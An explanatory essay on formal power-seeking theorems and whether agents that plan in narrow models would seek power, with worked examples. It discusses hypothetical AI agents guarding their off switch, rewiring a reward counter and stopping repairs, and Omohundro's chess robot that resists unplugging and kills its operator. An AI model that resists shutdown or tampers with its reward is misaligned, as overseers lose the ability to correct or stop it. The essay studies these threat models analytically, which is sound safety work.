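# Whether power-seeking incentives reach beyond the world an agent models

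## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and about which world?

In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some result, such as a program that picks moves in a game or a robot that picks a route across a warehouse. Many agents choose with the help of a planning model, an internal description of the possible states of things and of what each action would lead to. The environment is the world that the actions actually change, and it usually contains much more than the planning model describes. For example, a game-playing program may model only the board and its pieces, even though it runs on a computer that draws current from a grid and stands in a room with people in it.

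Power-seeking is behaviour that increases an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are, such as staying switched on or gathering resources. AI safety researchers worry that capable agents would do this in ways that harm people, and several have tried to prove that the tendency is general. Their theorems concern a fully specified environment. To judge whether they imply anything about an agent that plans with a description of one small domain, we first need to know what they establish.

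Before the proofs existed, Stephen Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that most highly capable systems would have reasons to preserve themselves and amass resources. In 2012 Nick Bostrom refined this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates the thesis with a machine whose only task is to make paperclips. Survival is not one of its final goals, but it predicts that there will be fewer paperclips if someone destroys it, which is reason enough to stay in working order.

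### Markov decision processes and POWER

Most of the later theorems build on those in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). Their setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical description of a problem that involves a sequence of choices. It has a finite set of states and a set of actions available in each. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state.

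A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value from a state is the sum of the rewards it would collect from there, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. A higher γ gives later rewards more weight, from almost none when γ is near 0 to nearly as much as present rewards when γ is near 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Turner and colleagues hold the states, actions and transitions fixed, vary the reward function, and ask what the optimal policies have in common.

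Their measure of a state's power is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a random draw of its reward function:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here R(s) is the reward of the state s, V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects starting from s, and E is the average over the draw. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already at s and cannot change that reward. A discounted sum over an endless future grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor in front rescales it to something like a reward per step.

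A small map illustrates the measure. From the starting state, the agent has three moves. One leads to a terminal state, which represents shutdown and which the agent can never leave. The left move leads to a room with two states, A and B. The agent can stay in A indefinitely, but from B it must return to A on the next step. The right move leads to a room with states C and D, where the agent can stay in either state or move between them. It can't return to the start from either room. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

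The agent has no choices to make at the terminal state. If the reward there is x, the agent collects x at every later step, and the discounted sum of those later rewards is xγ/(1 − γ). Multiplying this sum by the factor (1 − γ)/γ in the definition of POWER leaves x. Since x is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, its average is 1/2, so the terminal state has POWER 1/2.

At C the agent can move to whichever state has the higher reward and stay there. Every later step then yields the larger of two draws, and the same cancelling leaves just that number. Its average is 2/3, because two random points cut the interval from 0 to 1 into three pieces of equal average length, and the larger point sits at the end of the second piece. With n lasting options one step away, the average would be n/(n + 1). State A is in between for any agent that looks further than one step ahead. If B has the higher reward, the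 agent can collect it only every other step, and the POWER of A is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1.

### Why most reward functions favour more options

Drawing rewards uniformly is an assumption, and a different distribution can reverse the ranking. If the terminal state is certain to be the only state with reward, it has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a claim that holds whatever one believes about the reward function. They got it by counting permutations, which are ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states.

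If a reward function makes the left room worth more than the right, swapping A's reward with C's and B's with D's makes the right room worth more. For example, if the reward is 1 for A and for B and 0 everywhere else, then after the swap the right room yields 1 at every step and the left room yields nothing. The reversal holds in general because anything the agent can do between A and B, it can also do between C and D. The right room is therefore worth at least as much after the swap as the left room was before. For the same reason, the left room is now worth at most as much as the right room was before. Since the left room was worth more before the swap, the right room must be worth more after it.

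Swapping twice restores the original, so no two reward functions share a partner. Each function that favours the left room therefore has its own partner that favours the right, so the left-favouring functions cannot be the majority. They can be the minority because the right room has an extra option, staying in D. For example, a reward function might give 1 in B and D and 0 everywhere else. An agent in the left room then collects 1 every second step, while an agent in the right room collects 1 at every step. The swap leaves this function unchanged, so it is its own partner and favours the right room without having a left-favouring partner.

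"Most" here means that if you take any reward function and list every way of reassigning its rewards to states, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the room with more options as favour the other. This counts every function equally. Turner and colleagues point out that in practice people may be more likely to specify some functions than others, and much of the later dispute is about that.

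### From options to shutdown

Exact copies of one region inside another are rare, as the paper acknowledges, and its more widely applicable results concern agents that maximise average reward over an endless run, the limiting case γ = 1. Such an agent's average reward depends only on the long-run pattern it settles into, meaning the share of time it spends in each state, and not on the states it passes through first. Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these patterns. Suppose one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, and no other pattern worth choosing shares a state with either. Then, for most reward functions in the sense just given, it is optimal to settle into a pattern from the larger set rather than the smaller.

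Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, optimal policies tend to settle somewhere other than the first, and if it can also reach a third, the tendency is strict. The corollary concerns only where the agent settles, so a robot may still pause in the middle of a room and move on. But a terminal state has no exit, so a policy that settles elsewhere must never enter it. Designers commonly represent shutdown as a terminal state, and in those models the corollary implies that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

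Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as their example, keeping the maze, the ghosts and the rules of movement but removing the score. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that shows the final position and never changes. In the situation they describe, going left leads to death, while other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run patterns, so for most reward functions the average-optimal player does not go left. Few of those reward functions resemble the usual score. If game over were one of 1,001 states in which the player could stay forever, and each state's reward were drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, game over would have at most a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the best place to end.

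None of this is true by definition. An appendix gives a map in which one state has POWER 3/4 and its neighbour 2/3, yet for a randomly drawn reward function, moving to the neighbour is optimal with probability 2/3 and moving to the more powerful state with probability only 1/3.

### The world in the theorem

The theorems assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, that it follows an optimal policy, and that the transition function is given as part of the problem. Learned systems rarely follow optimal policies, although *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to a wide range of other decision procedures. Turner and colleagues are explicit about the first three assumptions. They expect the main conclusions to generalise, but add that the results do not mathematically prove that a superintelligent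 system would seek power.

The transition function matters most for an agent with a narrow model. The theorem doesn't refer to what the agent knows or believes. The mathematician writes down the states and transitions, works out which policies are best under them, and compares those policies across reward functions. So "the agent seeks power" is shorthand for "optimal policies in this MDP tend to lead to states from which more of this MDP is attainable". The Pac-Man MDP, for example, contains ghosts and a game-over state but no console or wall socket, so a proof about that MDP doesn't apply to the console or the socket.

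What an agent knows can even reverse which way it should go. In another appendix, Turner and colleagues imagine an agent choosing between two junctions. The first leads to two final states, each reached by half of the available actions. The second leads to three, but two of those are reached by only one action each out of 10^(10^10), so the agent has no realistic chance of finding them by trial. Under the paper's main definition, the second junction has more POWER. Yet an agent that knows only how to reach the common destinations is better placed at the first, where it has two usable options instead of one. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the best policy the agent knows about for each reward function. With uniformly distributed rewards, the starting point's value is 1/2 for an agent that knows nothing and acts at random, 3/4 once it can find three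 of the five final states, and 5/6 when it knows everything. This version still uses the true transition function to calculate what each policy achieves, so the agent's ignorance limits what it can do but doesn't change the world in which it is scored.

The more recent *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the value of an action relative to a specified environment model. One action is better than another if it leads to a better expected result within that model. The ranking of actions may therefore change when the model changes, even if the goal stays the same.

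Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe of separate regions, in which the agent may have no preference about what happens in one of them. They prove that if resources from that region would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every optimal strategy interferes with it. In their toy version, each region is a row of bits. The agent wants ones in the regions it cares about, and it can burn a bit anywhere to gain a unit of energy, which it can then spend on flipping another bit. Given enough zeros elsewhere, it burns all the bits in the region it is indifferent to, or all but one. This is bad news for people who hope that an indifferent machine would leave them alone. But the theorem assumes that the agent already represents the region, the actions available there and their yields. It does not cover an agent with no representation of the region, so it is easy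 to misapply to narrow agents. Benson-Tilsen and Soares remark that assuming a perfect maximiser comes close to assuming omniscience.

### Useful is not the same as pursued

Philosophers have disputed the step from these theorems to predictions about behaviour. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines: that power would help with many goals, and that many agents would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The argument for catastrophe needs a third and much stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Shutdown avoidance is not enough to support this claim, because an agent that resists being switched off causes a catastrophe only if it was already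 doing something catastrophic, and the theorems do not establish whether it would be.

Thorstad also applies the counting argument to a model in which the shutdown state is replaced by Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in. Either that is right, and the danger has an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that all these states amount to much the same thing. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, which also weakens the case for shutdown avoidance. The theorems remain valid, but the example shows that what they imply about an agent depends heavily on how the modeller divides the world into states, since shutdown counts as one option because the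 modeller represented it as one state.

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, whatever most permutations of those values would favour. An agent that values shutdown at 3, the left room at 2 and the right room at 1 will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of those numbers would have sent it elsewhere. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They grant that designers try to specify good reward functions, so assuming an arbitrary one is right only for someone with no other information. They reply that it may still be hard to pick out the functions that carry no bad incentive. That is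 a claim about how well specification and training work, and the theorems do not model either. Thorstad seems to be right on this point, because we can infer a probability from a majority of permutations only if we also have some account of where goals come from.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants the assumption that Thorstad disputes. He supposes that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she is then more likely to make than chance would predict. He finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to luck, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, hoarding resources would delay her. The second bias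 is open to dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The first and third biases can also conflict. Plans that gain power are more numerous, because they branch more, but they also leave more to chance, and Gallow has written that he has no idea which effect is stronger in a given decision.

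His set-up differs from that of Turner and colleagues in that Sia's desires range over ways the world could be "for all Sia is in a position to know". This bears on narrow agents because no two of these possibilities differ in a feature of the environment that she has never represented.

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the most careful defence, addressing Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). It replaces the MDP and its stream of rewards with a finite tree of choices and chance events that leads to a final outcome. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, as an all-purpose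 resource might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get there, though perhaps only a tiny one. This willingness to take a risk for power partly answers the complaint about usefulness and pursuit. With some idealisation, survival fits the pattern, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do.

Real choices are seldom so easy to rank, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A second position lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one disastrous outcome prefers the first position, because the second would leave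 a 1/6 chance of disaster. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, because it gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. We therefore can't say which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals. Gaining power in this sense also doesn't always mean taking it from others. If a group of friends ordering pizza would each defer to any suggestion, every one of them has complete control over the toppings.

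Tarsney thinks the prediction becomes strong again when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Almost any expected-utility maximiser would then be tempted to seek that power, unless doing so required large sacrifices or its prospects were already very good. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, where the outcomes come from a finite set that the theorist lists at the start. If the outcomes are a win, a loss and a draw in a game, a player that can force any of the three already has absolute power, and more money or electricity would not add to it.

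## What do they predict for an agent that plans in its own model?

The power-seeking proofs hold for any MDP, whether or not its states and transitions match the real world, so they apply to the MDP in an agent's planning model. If the agent plans optimally in that model, the proofs imply that most reward functions over the model's states favour plans that keep more of those states within reach. But the proofs don't cover how those plans affect anything outside the model.

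We need to know how the model maps onto the environment to answer that. Many situations in the environment may count as one state in the model, and each action in the model corresponds to some physical event. "Move left" could change a few bits of memory in one machine and turn a two-tonne vehicle in another, even if both run the same planner on the same model.

Thorstad's Dreamland example showed that the theorems' implications depend on how a theorist divides the world into states. An agent that plans in its own model already has such a division, so the theorist doesn't have to choose one. Turner has made this point in an exchange with critics, one of whom proposed a Pac-Man with only three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. If an agent encoded the game this way, it would have one lasting state on each side, so the counting argument would give no preference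 for survival. If it distinguished billions of ways to die and only a few ways to survive, most reward functions would favour dying. Engineers can check which description fits by looking at how the agent encodes the game. However, Turner assumes that the transitions between the encoded states are the true ones, and a planning model can get those wrong too.

Turner has also discussed a chatbot that sells things. Suppose its state is just the text of the conversation so far, and it can always add another message. Every sequence of messages then leads to its own state, with the same number of possible continuations. If we draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution, all states have the same POWER, and no common means serves most reward functions. Turner says the chatbot isn't concerned with real-world resources because it isn't modelling them. His critic replied that the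 reward might be the money the customer pays, in which case the best message might trick the customer into running a program that takes over computers and keeps the payments coming. Both can be right, because Turner's claim is about most reward functions over a model of the text, while the critic's is about one reward function in a model that also contains the computers and the bank.

What an agent has reason to do about an outside variable, such as the power supply or the people nearby, depends on whether the environment contains a coupling, a causal link through which that variable can affect the domain, and whether the planning model includes that coupling. Turner and colleagues do not work through the possible combinations, so the derivations below are not theirs. They need only the standard definition of value, and the numbers are invented for illustration.

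### When nothing outside affects the domain

Split each state of the environment into two parts, d for the state of the domain and w for everything outside it. Suppose that the reward depends only on d, and that the next d depends only on the current d and the agent's action. The action may still change w, but w never feeds back into the domain. The best value attainable from a state then satisfies

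V*(d, w) = R(d) + γ × max_a E[ V*(d′, w′) ]

where d′ and w′ are the two parts of the next state, and the agent picks the action a with the highest expected value E. We can find V* by starting with a guess of 0 for every state and applying the right-hand side over and over. The first guess doesn't depend on w. If one guess doesn't depend on w, neither does the next, because R(d) doesn't involve w and neither do the chances of reaching each d′. With γ below 1 the guesses converge on V*, so V* doesn't depend on w either. Any two actions with the same effect on d therefore have the same value, whatever they do to w.

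The agent can have a perfect model of the people next door and still gain nothing by controlling them, as long as they can't affect its domain and its reward doesn't depend on them.

The condition on the reward matters because, when we apply the theorems to the whole environment, many of the reward functions we count belong to agents that care about the outside for its own sake. Suppose an environment has one domain bit and one outside bit, so four states, and the reward is 1 in the two states where the domain bit is on. There are six ways to reassign these rewards to states, and in four of them the reward depends on the outside bit. We can therefore infer little about an agent whose reward ignores the outside from what holds for a majority of the reward functions counted.

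An agent that is indifferent to the world outside its model can still damage it. Suppose two routes deliver a parcel at the same time, and one goes through a neighbour's flower bed. The flowers don't affect the value of either route, so the routes tie, and the choice depends on something arbitrary, such as which route the code lists first. If the route through the flowers is a tenth of a second faster, the agent takes it every time. Damage outside the model has no weight in the agent's choice, so no amount of it can outweigh a gain inside the model.

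A reward that depends on more of the world can offer some protection. Turner and colleagues mention a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase removes options, so their results suggest that optimal policies tend not to break it straight away. This holds for most reward functions over states that include the vase. If the reward ignores the vase and the vase doesn't affect the task, the robot gains nothing by keeping it intact. The incentive to keep options open, which can protect the vase, is the same one that worries people when it leads an agent to avoid being switched off.

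Turner's thought experiment, *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*, takes separation to its limit. A person in one half of a universe writes a utility function for an AI in the other half. After that, neither half can affect the other. Turner assumes that the AI's utility is the sum of a term for each half. The AI cannot change the term for the human half, so that term adds the same constant to the expected utility of every plan. If the AI judges actions by what they cause, it has no reason to kill the person or seek power over them, even if its goals are badly wrong.

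The example shows that power-seeking endangers people only in some environments, however capable the AI is, but not that an isolated AI would seek no power. A commenter on the post pointed out that an AI alone in its half may still have reasons to preserve itself, improve its thinking and technology, and acquire resources. Turner agrees that it could also do harm there, for instance by simulating people and torturing them. An AI with a different decision theory might commit in advance to minimising human utility unless the human half gave it everything it could want. Getting the AI to do anything good with its half would still be hard, since an incomplete objective would lead to poor results there as it would here. Another commenter objected that the stakes are lower only for someone who doesn't much care about the AI's half. That seems fair, though such an AI at least can't kill the person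 who made it.

Turner puts the separation in the environment, which is the important limitation for an agent with a narrow model. His AI would leave the human half alone even if it had a complete and accurate model of it. A warehouse robot whose model omits the people in the building still shares the building with them, so it is separated from them only in its model.

### A machine with an off switch

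Most real domains have couplings. For example, a machine might earn 1 at every step while it is on and nothing once it is off, with a discount rate of 0.9. After each step, there is a 0.1 chance that someone switches it off for good. The machine can prevent this by spending its first step guarding the switch, but it earns nothing during that step.

If the agent guards, it earns 0 now and 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9. If it doesn't guard, it earns 1 now, and each further step multiplies the expected reward by 0.9 for the discount and by another 0.9 for the chance that the machine is still on. That total is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so guarding is better in the true MDP.

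In a planning model that omits the switch, guarding is still worth 9, but not guarding is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, because the model has the machine running forever. So the machine goes straight to work, predicts a total of 10 and gets 5.26 on average. It leaves the switch unguarded because guarding looks like a wasted step, not because it is obedient. Since its model has no switch, it would also take no care to keep the switch within people's reach. If it could earn slightly more by working in a spot that happened to block the switch, it would work there, and people would be unable to turn it off even though its model has no "off" state.

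| Is there a switch? | Does the model include it? | Choice | Predicted value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Work | 10 | 10 |
| Yes | No | Work | 10 | 5.26 |
| Yes | Yes | Guard | 9 | 9 |
| No | Yes | Guard | 9 | 9 |

A model can also contain a coupling that doesn't exist, as in the last row. The machine then gives up one unit of reward to protect itself against a danger that isn't real.

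An agent may also be unsure whether there is a switch. Suppose the machine chooses once whether to guard, and assigns probability q to there being a switch. Guarding is worth 9 either way. Not guarding is worth 5.26 if there is a switch and 10 if there isn't, which averages 10 − 4.74q. Guarding is therefore better when q exceeds 1/4.74, or about 0.21. Letting the machine put off guarding until a later step doesn't change this threshold. The machine does best to guard at the first step if q is above the threshold, and never to guard if q is below it.

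The threshold depends heavily on how far ahead the machine looks. The machine loses 1 by guarding if there is no switch, so the threshold is 1 divided by what it would lose to the switch if it didn't guard. At a discount rate of 0.99 that loss is about 91, and the machine guards once it assigns the switch a probability of about 1.1%. At any discount rate below about 0.76, it wouldn't guard even if it assigned the switch a probability of 1. So the machine must represent the switch to have a reason to guard it, but representing it isn't always enough.

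Turner has listed uncertainty of this kind among the limits of the original theorems. Turner and Tadepalli extend the theorems to agents that don't plan optimally or can't observe everything. They find that power-seeking tendencies arise whenever a decision procedure is retargetable, which roughly means that changing a parameter, such as its goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. But if the available goals cover only domain outcomes, changing the goal redirects the agent only among those outcomes. A planner would still have no reason to influence anything else unless its model contained a coupling.

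An agent can gain power in the environment without representing that power, if the options in its model are also options in the world. For example, a trading program might model prices, its holdings and its cash balance. More cash lets it make more trades, so most goals defined over its holdings would favour having more cash. The cash is real money, and the program would accumulate it without representing the lawyers or computers it could buy. The program wouldn't hire lawyers, since it has no action for doing so, but its owner would have more money to hire them, and whoever was on the other side of its trades would be poorer.

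### Rewards that depend on a few features

In practice, rewards rarely depend on every detail of a state. A Pac-Man program gets points for eating dots, and a football program gets points for touchdowns. Turner has worked out what happens to the counting argument when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features and we permute the weights instead of the rewards of individual states.

In his smallest example, the agent can end up in one of two states on the left or three on the right. If every state can have its own reward, the theorems guarantee only that at least half of the reassignments favour the right. Suppose instead that the reward depends only on the shape on the agent's square, and the left has a triangle while the right has a circle and a star. Whatever three weights we choose for the shapes, the largest belongs to the circle or the star in two out of three arrangements, so at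 least two thirds favour the right. Ignoring detail strengthens the tendency here, but it can also weaken it. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", half the arrangements favour each, even where rewards on individual states would favour survival by a thousand to one.

The guarantee can also fail completely. In another map, the reward depends on the agent's coordinates, which are negative on the left and positive on the right. An agent with two negative weights goes left, and no rearrangement of the weights makes it go right. Turner's condition for the theorem to carry over is that swapping the states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then swapping the features.

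For an agent with a narrow task, the natural features are those of the domain. Two states that differ only in an outside variable then have the same features, so the agent cannot prefer one to the other for its own sake, though it may still prefer one as a means to something else. In one of Turner's examples, an agent plays Minecraft, and its reward is a weighted sum of the iron ore and coal in chests near its starting point after two days of game time. The player's health is not a feature. If either weight is positive and the learning process is good enough, the agent still tends to stay alive, presumably because a dead player gathers less ore. If both weights are negative, it doesn't put anything in the chests.

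An outside variable can matter to a planner as health does here. So an agent whose reward covers only domain features has no reason to influence the outside in two situations: when nothing outside affects those features, and when something does but the planning model omits it.

### Reward as a state and reward as a signal

So far the reward has been a function of the state, so the planner predicts which states a plan would lead to and adds up their rewards. Many descriptions of learning agents instead treat the reward as an input from the environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes one example, the framework behind AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. At each step the agent sends out an action and receives an observation and a reward. In a physical machine, that reward has to arrive through something, such as a counter, a wire or a person pressing a button.

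The difference can change what a planner does even if its knowledge of the world stays the same. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each box it packs, packs one box per step and has a discount rate of 0.9. It could instead spend one step rewiring the counter that records its reward, so that the counter reads 5 at every later step. If the reward depends on the boxes actually packed, the rewiring plan is worth at most 9, while packing from the start is worth 10. If the reward is whatever the counter reads, the rewiring plan is worth 0.9 × 50, or 45.

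A narrow task therefore doesn't keep a planner's interests narrow if the reward is a signal, because the counter is an outside variable that then affects the reward directly. A robot that doesn't represent the counter will keep packing boxes, just as the machine that didn't represent the switch kept working. Once the robot represents the counter as something it can change, it has a reason to seize the counter, and perhaps to stop anyone who might repair it.

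Turner expects something like this in most of his separated universes where the AI has the wrong goal. An AI would create and harm people only if its designers were already quite good at giving it goals, so he thinks it would more likely stimulate its own reward signal forever, which researchers call wireheading. Elsewhere he cautions against assuming that a trained system pursues reward at all, since in many training methods the reward only affects how strongly each experience changes the system. The robot with the counter explicitly plans to maximise predicted reward, but a trained system needn't do so.

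### Agents with non-human models

An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Wang's *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) argues that warnings about AGIs seeking power often assume that their world models, meaning their internal representations of how the world works, will resemble ours. If they don't, it is unclear whether AGIs would pursue the kinds of power that people usually discuss, or any familiar kind. Wang doesn't conclude that we would be safe, because an AGI with a non-human model might discover kinds of power that nobody has listed. Wang therefore wants researchers to work on aligning world models as well as values.

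If nothing outside can affect the domain and the reward ignores the outside, Wang's conclusion holds for any accurate model, human or not. The machine that didn't represent its switch is better support for Wang, because it had no reason to guard the switch even though survival is one of the most familiar kinds of power. The trading program is a partial exception, since it accumulates money even though its model is nothing like a human picture of the world.

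Wang's argument is weaker where the model includes the coupling, because a model can do that and still be very unlike ours. A planner uses its model to predict the rewards of each plan. If two models predict the same rewards with the same probabilities for every plan, they rank the plans in the same order, however differently they divide up the world. The machine doesn't need a concept of a switch, an operator or death if it has a variable whose value predicts that rewards will stop unless it first performs a certain action. Wang's argument therefore depends on AGIs having models that disagree with ours about what actions lead to, and unfamiliar concepts alone don't guarantee that.

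There is some reason to doubt that capable agents would disagree with us much about this. Without assuming that agents have world models, *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that sufficiently general agents must have learned to predict how their environment evolves. It also gives an algorithm that recovers the agent's model with bounded error. Such an agent therefore has less room to be wrong about the parts of the world its success depends on. But the proof doesn't imply that a program that is good at every task in one domain must model anything beyond that domain.

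Still, Wang is right to question the assumption. Tarsney points out that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis. An assumption about the agent's model weakens that support further.

The warning about unfamiliar power holds up better than the doubt about familiar power. Suppose a machine's pattern of electricity use affects which jobs its operators cancel, and nobody has noticed. If the machine models this link, it has the same sort of reason to adjust its electricity use as it had to guard the switch, and people watching the switch would see nothing unusual.

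## Would a chess program resist being switched off?

The best-known example of an AI that resists shutdown despite having a harmless goal is the chess-playing robot that opens Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro claims that the robot will be dangerous unless its makers design it very carefully. Without special precautions, he says, it will resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources whatever the risk to anyone else. Chess programs have played better than any human for many years, and nobody seems to have caught an ordinary one doing any of this. This is consistent with Omohundro's claim, because his robot plans with a very different model from the ones ordinary chess programs use.

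Omohundro (2013) gives the fullest version of the story in *Rational agents have universal drives*. The robot has a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs it, it will win no more games, so it tries to prevent that. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, because nothing in the utility function counts against murder. It also has reasons to break into computers for more computing power and to rob banks for money to spend on chess books and tutors.

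Besides chess, this robot has to know that it runs on a machine with a plug, that a particular person means to pull the plug, and that money buys tuition. It also needs some way to act on those facts. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the argument to the claim that a robot that wants to play good chess should try to stay on if it could play none once switched off. He says that his nine-year-old nephew followed this easily. But the nephew already knew what an off switch does, and a planner's model may not include one.

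Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions in the world most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it is built from neural networks or theorem provers. He argues that such systems will want to improve their own software and will therefore study it closely, which is his account of how they would come to know about themselves. But a chess program has a reason to study its software only if it already represents that software as something its actions could change. The drive to self-improve could therefore explain how a rough self-model becomes more detailed, but not how the program first acquired one.

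*Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry in an online glossary of AI safety, describes a related story in which someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, and humanity dies in the process. The entry says the idea may have come from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and Bostrom has used a version in which the machine converts the Earth.

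Pure mathematics contains even less of the physical world than chess does. A simple theorem prover might represent a state as the list of statements it has proved so far, and an action as applying a rule of logic to some of them. No sequence of these actions leads to a state with more computers in it. The machine in the story must also represent the hardware that runs its search, and the facts that it could make more hardware out of matter and that this would raise its chance of finding a proof. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, says that a program doesn't automatically treat computing power as useful unless it represents itself as a program that achieves more of its goals when it runs on more resources.

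### How a chess engine chooses a move

A chess engine takes a position and returns a move. It records which piece, if any, stands on each of the 64 squares, whose turn it is, and a few other facts that the rules require, such as whether each king may still castle. It then uses the rules to generate every legal move, every legal reply to each move, and so on, forming a branching tree of positions. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so there are 400 positions after one move by each side.

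The tree soon grows too large to search completely, so the engine stops at some depth and applies an evaluation, a formula or neural network that estimates how good a position is for the engine. It works backwards from these estimates, assuming that it will pick the highest number on its own turns and that its opponent will pick the lowest. Suppose one move allows replies worth +3 and −1, while another allows replies worth +2 and +1. The first move is worth −1 and the second +1, so the engine plays the second. If it examined the second move first, it could reject the other as soon as it found the reply worth −1, because that move could then be worth at most −1. Skipping the remaining replies in this way lets an engine look much further ahead.

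The engine's search tree contains only chess positions and the legal moves between them, so nothing in it represents a power switch. The evaluation depends only on the position. If someone is walking towards the plug, the evaluations stay the same and the engine chooses the same move. Searching deeper only adds more chess positions. Even a complete search, which would settle whether each position is won, drawn or lost, would include no line of play in which the computer loses power.

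Chess engines usually receive one fact from outside the board, the time left on their clock. But typically a separate routine uses it to decide how long to search, and the positions in the search tree don't record it. So a program can respond to a piece of information without including it in the model it uses to compare moves.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned to evaluate chess positions by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates the likely result from a position and how promising each move is, and the search mostly explores the promising moves. But the designers gave AlphaZero the rules, and the search uses them to work out the position after each move. We therefore know that the program plans over chess positions, even though the network's estimates may be hard to interpret.

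DeepMind's later program MuZero learned the model as well. One part of its network turns the board into a list of numbers. A second part takes that list and a possible move and predicts the next list and any immediate reward. A third estimates the result of the game and the promising moves from each list. Training adjusts all three parts together so that the predicted rewards, results and moves match what happens in play, but it doesn't require the lists to be readable as chess positions. MuZero is given the legal moves in the actual position, but deeper in its search it may consider illegal moves or continue past checkmate. It still plays chess about as well as AlphaZero.

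We therefore can't answer the question about the switch by reading MuZero's states, and have to consider what its training could have taught it. MuZero learned chess from the positions, moves and results of games against itself. A power cut is never one of the moves, and predicting one wouldn't help MuZero predict the result of a recorded game, so its model of chess very probably doesn't include the plug. This conclusion depends on the training data and might not hold for a program that learned from a camera pointed at the room.

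### Gaining power on the board

An engine has no reason to protect its power supply, but it can still seek power within the game. If we fix how the opponent plays, chess becomes a Markov decision process, with the engine's moves as actions and the opponent's replies as part of the transitions. Having more pieces, more available moves and a safe king helps with many aims, such as giving checkmate, promoting a pawn or capturing a particular bishop. A knight can reach eight squares from the middle of the board but only two from a corner. Losing a queen on an open board can take away 27 moves. Checkmate is the game's equivalent of shutdown because it ends all the losing side's plans.

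Engines don't collect these advantages for their own sake. Arbital points out that a strong chess program will often protect its pawns, but will give one up whenever that makes checkmate more likely. Extra material can also be a burden if the aim is different, as in losing chess, a variant in which players win by getting rid of all their pieces.

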